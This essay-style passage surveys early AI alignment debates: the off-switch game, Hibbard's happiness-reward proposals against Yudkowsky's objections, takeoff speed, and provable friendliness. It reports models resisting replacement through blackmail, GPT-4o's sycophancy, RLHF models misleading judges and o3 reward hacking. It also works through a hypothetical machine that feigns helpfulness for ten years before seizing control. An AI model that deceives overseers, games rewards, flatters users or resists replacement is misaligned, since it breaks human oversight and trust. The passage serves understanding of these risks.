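In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Berkeley computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues later studied a similar idea mathematically. Their robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot doesn't know *U*, the value of the plan to that person. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. If the person stops every harmful plan and allows every good one, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either alternative.

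Suppose the plan is to drug everyone, and it has a 0.9 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −1000. Acting at once has an expected value of −91. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot waits. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

This depends on how well the person judges. If they always allow the good plan but fail to stop the harmful one with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 100*e*, and the robot does better by switching itself off when *e* is above 9%. People may also stop good plans by mistake, so a robot that is confident in its plan and thinks people are poor judges has a reason to go ahead without them.

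AI companies have relied more on another method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Shane Legg and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A program called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do what the reward model scored highly. About 900 choices were enough to teach it a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code. In another task, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Companies later used versions of the method to train language models.

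The method lets a machine learn what its programmers want without a full definition from them, as Yudkowsky had hoped. But the reward model normally gives a single estimate, and training pushes the system to score highly on it even where it is wrong. Developers can train several reward models and be cautious where the models disagree, but models that learn from the same choices may make the same mistakes. Accounting for uncertainty during training also doesn't ensure that the finished system will treat its own goals as guesses or seek correction from people. In the blackmail study by Lynch and colleagues, several language models tried to stop the company from replacing them.

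Even a truly uncertain machine has a reason to accept correction only while it expects to learn from it. Once it believes it has learned all it can about what people want, it may override their protests. Yudkowsky later raised this objection as the problem of "fully updated deference". The machine may also have started with the wrong list of possibilities. If the AI in the earlier example had never considered that its programmers might mean real welfare, it would have given that meaning a probability of zero. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the AI could ask its programmers what they meant and still misunderstand the answer.

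## Could kindness be trained into a machine by rewarding human happiness?

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was supposed to work out what its programmers meant by Friendliness. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed that people had to build benevolence into a machine, but he thought the machine would have to learn it from rewards, much as a baby comes to love its mother before it understands language.

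### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, began by rejecting laws. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots obey built-in laws that forbid them to injure people. Hibbard thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant the values that reward or punish behaviour while a mind is learning. The main one would be unconditional love for all humans, and programmers would create it in four steps:

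1. They train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its basic values.
3. The intelligent machine receives a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.
4. It also learns to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions count as rewards too.

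Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. He warned that a machine maximising average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people score 8, 6 and 1 for happiness, an average of 5. If the least happy person dies, the average rises to 7. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother, who values each child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any interests of its own. Even a wish to be with us could cause trouble if we preferred to be alone, so he suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted its company.

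In May 2003, in a thread criticising Yudkowsky's institute on SL4, a mailing list where much of the Friendly AI debate took place, Hibbard explained why he started with faces and voices. He argued that a word such as "horse" has no real meaning for a machine until the machine has connected it with the sight, sound and smell of horses, and that the same is true of "friendliness". A machine has to learn a great deal before it can understand a goal stated in words, and it can't learn without some values to reward its learning. A program that recognises smiles could supply values from the start. This is a good reason to want a goal that a machine can measure, but the machine also has to measure the right thing.

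### Drugs and mannequins

Durant Schoon, a subscriber who defended Yudkowsky's approach, doubted that rewarding human happiness would make a machine kind. He wrote that if the machine followed its values to the letter without understanding the reasons for them, tiny robots might invade us all and adjust our brain chemistry to keep us blissful. Hibbard answered on 16 May that brain chemicals bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this.

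Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard, who favoured regulating AI, to name one specific rule. Hibbard suggested that any sufficiently powerful learning machine should have "human happiness" as its only initial reward, measured by a program trained by experts in human behaviour. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoric drug would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

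Hibbard thought this described a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. As an example, he said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

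His answer rules out only some drugs. If a drug gives someone 10 points of happiness this year and takes away 2 points in each of the next ten years, they lose 10 points overall, and a machine that counts every year equally will reject it. But the machine would accept a drug that gave 10 points every year.

The mannequins are a harder problem for Hibbard. He had written to Schoon that the growth of simple values into richer ones is the same thing as the creation of subgoals in SIAI's theory. But a subgoal lasts only while it serves the goal above it. A machine might promote family life for many years because families make people smile, then stop once it could make mannequins that smile more. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he didn't want a tape recording, but his machine would start out valuing only the equivalent of the sound.

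### The tank story

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He also told a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network correctly classified all 100 new photographs the researchers tested it on, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

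In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 version of the chapter, Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. In an accompanying commentary, Colin Allen complained that he had first heard the story more than 25 years earlier. Allen wrote that if Yudkowsky was advising people not to rely on that type of network, this was hardly news.

Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky about the draft. He said he had never proposed using a neural network like the army's, and that he had replaced the 2001 proposal in a 2004 paper. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a smiley face for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory, because they described a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy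 but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. The result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the army wanted. In a second reply, he pointed out that if the army had wanted a weather detector, it would have thought a network that detected tanks just as stupid. In his words, "The AI *is* the code." It doesn't review what its programmers wrote and reject code that would do the wrong thing.

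Hibbard was right that the story proves little about reinforcement learning in general. He used the term for a type of problem, learning to act to gain reward, not a particular method of solving it, and he counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. But Yudkowsky complained that this made Hibbard's proposal hard to criticise, since Hibbard could answer any objection to a known method by saying that a future one would not have the fault.

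### Misrecognising happiness

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must lead to a "failure of intelligence" or a "failure of friendliness". Yudkowsky said he was discussing friendliness. But a machine could become unfriendly in two ways, and the exchange often mixed them up. It could learn a mistaken idea of happiness, or it could recognise happiness or smiles perfectly but pursue them in a terrible way.

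Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the dispute, *Magical Categories*, gives an example of a mistaken idea in which a machine learns what a smile is from a few labelled pictures and later, as a superintelligence, encounters things that were not among them. The two rules in this table are my own illustration of how the machine might generalise.

| What the machine sees | Rule A: a person is smiling | Rule B: there are two eyes above an upturned mouth |
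|---|---|---|
| Smiling people, in training | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning people, boats and cars, in training | No | No |
| A smiling person, later | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face, later | No | Yes |

Both rules fit all the training pictures, so the pictures alone don't determine which one the machine learns. Many other rules fit them too. If a picture has only 3 pixels, each black or white, there are 8 possible pictures and 256 (2⁸) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling 4 of the pictures still leaves 16 (2⁴) ways to sort the others. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. Which rule a machine learns depends on the kinds of rule its learning method is more likely to produce.

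The choice between rules A and B would matter enormously to a superintelligence. An adult's body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a smiley face takes a million atoms, the machine could turn one smiling person into about 7 × 10²¹ smiley faces. It would lose one smile by doing this under rule A, but gain that many under rule B.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but he denied that it would therefore put them in different classes. Someone can tell two photographs of the same person apart and still count both as photographs of that person.

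Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky on 15 June that people agree enough about how to classify things to understand each other, and that nearly all of them would say a molecular smiley face isn't human. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to classify as they do. This is a good answer to the argument from numbers, which would otherwise imply that no child could learn the word "smile" either.

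It is a weaker defence of the 2001 design because programmers train the recogniser in simple machines first and then hard-wire it. The superintelligence may later understand happiness far better than any human does, but the old recogniser would still decide the rewards. By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended hard-wiring. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably turn out badly.

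### Pursuing a bad reward correctly

Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for human smiles could be dangerous even if it recognised them perfectly. He supposed that Hibbard had taught a machine to count exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying the faces.

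Some invented numbers show why a machine rewarded for human happiness would behave well at first. Its reward is the average number of hours a day that people spend smiling, added up over a thousand years. If it is helpful, people smile for one hour a day. If it takes control and wires their faces into a smile, that rises to 24 hours. If it tries to take control and fails, people switch it off and it gets no more reward. An attempt would have a 5% chance of success now and a 90% chance in ten years.

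| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Help people for a thousand years | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 |
| Try to take control now | 0.05 × 24 × 1,000 = 1,200 |
| Help for ten years, then try to take control | 10 + 0.9 × 24 × 990 = 21,394 |

The machine chooses the last plan. For ten years its programmers see the behaviour they hoped for, and they would see the same from a machine that really cared about people. The smile-seeking machine understands what a smile is, so greater intelligence would only improve its chances of carrying out the plan. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay added that the smiles such a machine gets by pleasing its programmers are negligible compared with those it expects later, so it behaves well mainly to deceive the programmers. In the table, only 10 of the 21,394 points come from the helpful years.

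Hibbard could object that he wanted to reward happiness, and that smiles were only evidence of it. Rewarding happiness itself would rule out wiring people's faces to smile, but the machine might then alter their brains so that they were always happy. If Hibbard said that this isn't true happiness, he would be adding something to the reward that no face, voice or gesture had shown. He tried to make such an addition in his later work.

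### Hibbard's later designs

Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first set. Hibbard thought this was safer because technology would change how people looked and expressed themselves.

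Yudkowsky saw no important difference in the new design. He suggested that the machine might fill the world with tiny speakers chirping approval of its definition of happiness. The design does have a weakness of this kind, because the recogniser is rewarded for human agreement and also decides who counts as human. It would get more agreement by counting billions of talking dolls that always say yes than by relying on six billion people who often disagree. To prevent this, something other than the recogniser's own reward has to determine whose agreement counts.

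Hibbard also refined how the machine would add up people's happiness. He gave great weight to long-term happiness and more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and he proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy. If the lowest possible score is −10, killing the unhappiest of the three people in the earlier example changes the average from 5 to about 1.3, so the machine no longer benefits. But the same rule would reward the machine for keeping someone alive in agony against their will, since almost any life would score higher than death. Hibbard recognised that euthanasia was a difficult case and left it to politics.

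In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) wanted machines to promote long-term life satisfaction and to raise the happiness of the least happy people first. He noticed that someone who could not be consoled might take up all the machine's effort. The dead, with the lowest possible score, would cause the same problem. After the first death the lowest score could never rise, so a machine that aimed only to raise that score would have no reason to help anyone. Designers could exclude the dead, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

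In the same essay he called it absurd to suppose that humans could recognise people and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligence could. In June 2006 he gave Yudkowsky six conditions that a fair example should meet, including his rules about death and unhappiness and a recogniser that was as accurate as any human and kept learning as people changed. Yudkowsky dismissed them as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He agreed to add a footnote about the 2004 design but kept the old quotation, because he wanted an introductory passage from a peer-reviewed journal and found none as clear in the later paper. He also could think of no positive proposal in his own *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard calculation of the value of information.

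Six years later, Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the problem more calmly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, who posted on Less Wrong as lukeprog, was by then the director of SIAI. Hibbard now accepted that machines whose only goal is to obtain external rewards have problems. Such a machine has a reason to seize control of the source. In a paper then under review, "Model-Based Utility Functions", he proposed that a machine should first learn a model of the world and then score what the model represents. If the model is accurate, the machine gains nothing by tampering with a reward signal, because the people in the model are no better off.

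Hibbard also thought that machines should learn human values from people. He compared this to language, where programs that learned from large amounts of human writing had done better than programs that followed linguists' rules. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A machine that understands people's values may use that understanding only to predict or manipulate people, unless someone has given it the goal of satisfying those values.

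Hibbard answered that every reasonable person considers human extinction about the worst thing that could happen, so a wide range of methods for combining people's values would produce a machine that avoids it. Muehlhauser pointed out that some people think there are fates worse than death, and a few philosophers would welcome a painless extinction. Hibbard then changed his description of extinction from "maximally" negative to "nearly" maximally negative, and withdrew the word "broad" from his claim about the range of methods. But nobody can combine people's values inside a machine before working out how to make the machine pursue them. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He worried more about machines that would serve only a small, powerful group.

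### Machines that learn from human approval

AI companies now train language models in a way that resembles Hibbard's 2004 design. He proposed that some processes learn a model of the world by predicting what comes next, while others learn to act for human happiness. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for responses that people prefer. Approval differs from happiness, but both are human reactions that a machine can try to bring about, so the results are relevant to the dispute.

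Current models support Hibbard's confidence that machines can learn human categories. They easily distinguish a smiling person from a smiley face, and they can identify which one someone means when they want to make people happy. Later evidence also weakened one of Yudkowsky's comparisons. In 2008 he mocked the idea of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned superhuman chess by training a network on games against itself, although it also searched through possible moves.

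In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

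Yudkowsky had predicted that a machine would earn its reward in ways its makers did not want, and that it would pass their tests first. Both happened here on a small scale. But the model passed because nobody had designed a test for flattery, not because it was hiding the behavior until after its release, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version once users complained. The episode also partly supports Hibbard. OpenAI said in an earlier post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a mistake Hibbard had warned against when he told designers to give more weight to long-term happiness. But he didn't explain how to measure long-term happiness before training ends.

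Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages of text and by 18.3 points on programming problems. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone. Yudkowsky feared a similar result from the 2004 design, which rewards agreement, but in this study the agreement came from real people and not from speakers manufactured to provide it.

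*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, bears on Hibbard's charge of contradiction. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, or about 30%, and in fewer than 1% of attempts at another set. In one case, the model was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of cheating, it answered no every time. The scores came from software, not human approval, so the study doesn't test Hibbard's reward directly, but it shows that a machine can know what people want and still pursue the score. A machine could therefore pursue a bad reward without being too stupid to tell a drawing from a face, the assumption Hibbard had objected to.

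## Could friendliness be guaranteed, and who would hold the power?

To make people safe, the makers of a superintelligence would need to find the right goal for it and have good reason to believe that it had that goal and would keep it. They would also have to finish before anyone built a machine with a worse goal. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg doubted that anybody could prove an AI friendly. Eugene Leitl didn't want even a friendly machine to have so much power, and Bill Hibbard expected rich organisations to own such a machine. How serious these objections are depends partly on how fast the machine would improve.

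### How fast would AI improve?

Goertzel was working on an AI system called Webmind when he began discussing Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2000. That October, Yudkowsky told the extropians list that Goertzel seemed to imagine a Friendly AI that would grow more intelligent slowly and keep operating in a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very fast rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that designers should prepare for one.

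By 2003 Goertzel expected a faster takeoff. In a message of 23 May that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel called disagreement over the speed of the takeoff the most important division in the debate. Some people thought a radical insight into AI design could well lead to a hard takeoff, while others thought true AI would come gradually, giving regulation and peer review a chance to work. Goertzel himself predicted a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find it very reassuring.

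Suppose people need three months to notice a fault in an AI, find the cause and repair it. If the AI's abilities double every year, it will be about 19% more capable by the time they finish. If its abilities double every week, it will be about 8,000 times more capable, and it may no longer let anyone repair it. In a slow takeoff, engineers can also learn from one system's failure before they build the next, as aircraft designers learn from crashes. In a hard takeoff, the first serious failure could kill everyone, so the designers would have to rely on theory and on tests of much weaker machines.

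Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He thought that good judgement takes long experience, and noted that higher animals generally mature more slowly than lower ones. He admitted that if the change came too quickly for governments to act, worrying about regulation would be pointless.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the fullest treatment of the question. It collects blog posts they exchanged in late 2008, along with later material. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

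Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

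Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

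Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain, which did let one species take over the world. He thought Engelbart had failed for lack of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Suppose a new text editor makes typing instantaneous, but typing is only 10% of the work of inventing the next tool. The job then takes 90% as long, and an even better editor can't shorten it further. A tool that did 90% of the work instantly would cut the time to a tenth. If it did all the work, including the thinking, people would no longer set the pace. Engelbart's tools left the thinking to human brains, but a seed AI is supposed to improve its own thinking. Hanson could still reply that experiments and factories take time, no matter how fast the AI thinks.

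Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It will be smaller if competitors can copy one another or share standards. He pointed out that farming and industry had spread far more evenly than earlier innovations, and attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but objected when Hanson wrote as if a dominant competitor were unfriendly by definition. He argued that a mind more powerful than all others could be Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do.

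So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies offer models of similar ability, and each quickly learns what the others have done. However, the companies now use those models for part of the research on the next ones, the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind. It is still unclear how fast progress will be when the models do most of that work.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

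SIAI wanted a mathematical proof because it expected an AI to rewrite itself many times. Michael Wilson, who directed research at Bitphase AI, explained on a mailing list that if the original theory has flaws and the AI doesn't quickly correct them, repeated rewriting will probably carry its goals away from anything people want. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the goals, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the chance of damage is 1 in a million, the chance of survival is 99.9%. Engineers would find it very hard to establish such a low error rate by testing alone.

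Such a proof could apply to any goal. In *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010), Goertzel distinguished keeping an AI's goals stable from choosing them. A method that made an AI's kindness permanent would do the same for a paperclip maximiser's goal of making paperclips.

Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave a reason to doubt that mathematics can tell us enough about very intelligent systems. He studied programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such predictor, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though the second program is only slightly longer. It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of length *n* can produce must itself have a length of at least *n* − *c*, where *c* is a fixed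 number, so no simple program can learn to predict every such sequence.

Legg then showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity the analysis runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose that, for some large *n*, people could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity *n*. A short program could then find this predictor by checking all possible proofs in order. The program would have to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* binary digits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 digits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program. But we already know that the predictor cannot have a description much shorter than a million digits. This is a contradiction once *n* is large enough, so nobody can prove that the predictor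 works, although predictors that powerful do exist.

The blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* uses Legg's result to question whether anyone could prove that a superintelligence will be friendly everywhere and always. But the result is about predictive power, and designers may need to prove something different. The programmers of an ordinary chess program can prove that it will never make an illegal move, even though nobody can prove that it will beat every opponent. Similarly, an AI's designers might prove that it will not change its goal when it rewrites itself. Proving that it will never harm anyone is harder, because whether an action does harm depends on its consequences, which the AI has to predict. At best, a proof might show that the AI will always try to help, but not that it will succeed.

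Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use the undecidability result that Leitl had cited in 2000 to show that no general procedure can determine, for every AI, whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. But they also show that people can construct any number of aligned AIs by combining operations already proved to be aligned. This helps designers who build an AI that way from the start, but it doesn't help much with a language model, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system may be safe even if no available method can show that it is, and that people may trust an unsafe system because their evidence is incomplete.

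Hibbard used Gödel's theorem to argue against SIAI in 2005. He said that an AI covered by a formal proof would probably have to be based on a consistent mathematical system, and cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that any such machine must be less capable than humans. But Gödel showed only that some true statements can't be proved, and the statement that an AI keeps its goal need not be one of them. Penrose's argument also requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which most logicians doubt.

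Löb's theorem, a related result, did cause trouble for the institute. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an AI could build a successor and trust whatever the successor proves. The theorem implies that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The simplest way around this is to give the successor a weaker system than its maker's, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. The institute later found partial solutions, but none that anyone could use to verify a real AI.

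Even a correct proof might use the wrong definition of friendliness. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as putting the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if SIAI ever switched on an AI it had designed to be Friendly, though he admitted he had no tight argument for this. He quoted Wei Dai's fear that people would show a design to be safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of "safety", was wrong, which Wei Dai noted happens a lot in cryptography. Cryptographers can usually publish a correction, but whether people could correct such a mistake in an AI again depends on whether the takeoff would leave them time.

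*2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post in which Legg compared SIAI's plan for one provably correct system to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, which he thought "spells almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation to spread the risk by funding several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. This is a good way to find a design that works, but it would find a safe one only if the parent organisation could measure safety as easily as progress.

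Joshua Fox made a similar case in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which he wrote with Kaj Sotala in 2013. He preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. The first option gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome, and the second gives 10%. He also expected other projects to build powerful AI before SIAI finished, so people would need something to offer those projects. The comparison works only if the 40% figures are realistic, and a safety measure can look promising to its inventors yet have no chance of working against a machine cleverer than they are.

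### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's fullest reply to SIAI came in October 2010, after supporters of the institute had filled the comments on his blog. They told him that building an AI without a proof of its Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. Goertzel was himself an adviser to SIAI at the time, and had been its director of research while it was helping to fund his project, OpenCog.

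Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He found no clear argument for it in SIAI's writings, so he assembled one from what people around the institute often said.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. | Reasonably plausible, but he wasn't convinced. |
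| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon diverge from them. | He thought human values fairly robust, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human. He expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. |
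| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly AI. | He had no strong sense of the probability and expected experiments with early AIs to show what it depends on. |

He accepted that the argument makes sense if all its premises are true. Later, in a dialogue quoted by *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, he called the premise about random minds irrelevant because nobody proposes to build one. He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking goal system and raise it in a caring way. SIAI's supporters would answer that good intentions help only if the designers can get the right goals into the machine, and that getting them slightly wrong could be very bad.

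That answer also affects the premise that human values are fragile. Those values have survived great changes, but the people who held them all had much the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky worried that an AI's designers might leave something out. In 2009 he described a mind that has all our values except our dislike of boredom, and so repeats one pleasant experience forever. Goertzel agreed that human values are too vague to write down as a formula. He thought an AI would learn them best by interacting with people, though he accepted that the results would be hard to guarantee.

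Because the argument needs every premise to be true, moderate doubts about each one have a large combined effect. If someone gives the premises about values, takeoff and outcome an 80% chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. At 30% each, it is 2.7%. Goertzel gave no figures, so these are invented, but they show how he could reject the claim that his work was highly likely to kill everyone. But a 2.7% chance of killing the nearly seven billion people alive in 2010 amounts to an expected 180 million deaths or more. He was right that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely, but a disaster of this size would justify strong precautions even if it was unlikely.

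Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was feasible. A proof about a physical machine relies on our present understanding of physics, which may change. A proof also can't rule out unexpected threats, and his example was aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, might come close to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power. He suspected that any intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

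He proposed building early AIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Once researchers had a theory based on experiments, humanity would decide together whether to build a superintelligence, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Companies have since built early AIs and studied them much as he suggested. But they have also built more powerful ones without that collective decision, and nobody has the authority to make it for humanity.

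He also thought people would die if advanced AI were delayed, because it could help cure diseases. When people said he was risking a holocaust, he replied, "you're killing my grandma". He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff. A proof that an AI will do what its makers want does not protect anyone from makers who want destruction.

### Leitl's objection to perfect enforcement

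Leitl also worried about well-meaning programmers. In June 2002 he told the extropians list that a very small group would write its idea of the consensus into a runaway AI, which would enforce that idea as a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky answered on 8 June that this misrepresented his work. He wrote that any personal influence by the programmers is undue influence when all of humanity's future is at stake, and that how to avoid it is one of the deep questions a seed AI team has to answer. Leitl replied that he liked AI "just fine", but not an AI in a runaway loop with people trapped outside it as observers.

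The next day Leitl explained that he would object to the Sysop, Yudkowsky's imagined guardian machine, under any set of rules, because it would control the physical world completely and nobody could break the rules. He called absolute control and absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil", whatever the character of the being in charge. He also thought that society's rules work because they adapt, and that a fixed, strictly enforced consensus would lead to stagnation.

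Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics are intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between making a gun fail when someone points it at you and threatening that person with life in prison, except that the threat is less effective and involves retribution. He said the same about making slavery physically impossible instead of just illegal. But he called it "entirely evil" to adjust people's minds so that they never plan a crime.

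The comparison with physics leaves out the fact that somebody has to choose a Sysop's rules, unlike the law of gravity, and could choose badly. The history of slavery also supports Leitl. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law that required people in free states to help return those who had escaped slavery. Many disobeyed and hid the fugitives. A machine that enforced the law perfectly would have returned every fugitive. Imperfect enforcement lets people resist a bad law before the majority agrees that it is bad.

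Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would not enforce a fixed consensus. As in his 2001 design, it would learn how its programmers reach their moral judgements and keep improving those judgements itself. If Leitl had a good argument that perfect enforcement is evil, the AI would read it and agree. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of stagnation, but it assumes that the AI can recognise a good moral argument. If the makers get that wrong, nobody living under the Sysop could correct it, so a Sysop would need a much stronger guarantee than a machine people can switch off would.

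Yudkowsky added that he had stopped promoting the Sysop and pressed Leitl for an alternative. As in 2000, Leitl wanted to slow the most dangerous experiments while people made themselves less vulnerable, mainly by uploading. According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once suggested that a small group of uploads should scan a few million people, distribute them around the solar system, and only then begin to enhance themselves. Leitl had later told him not to take the plan seriously. Yudkowsky asked how the world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people before anyone used some of it to build an AI.

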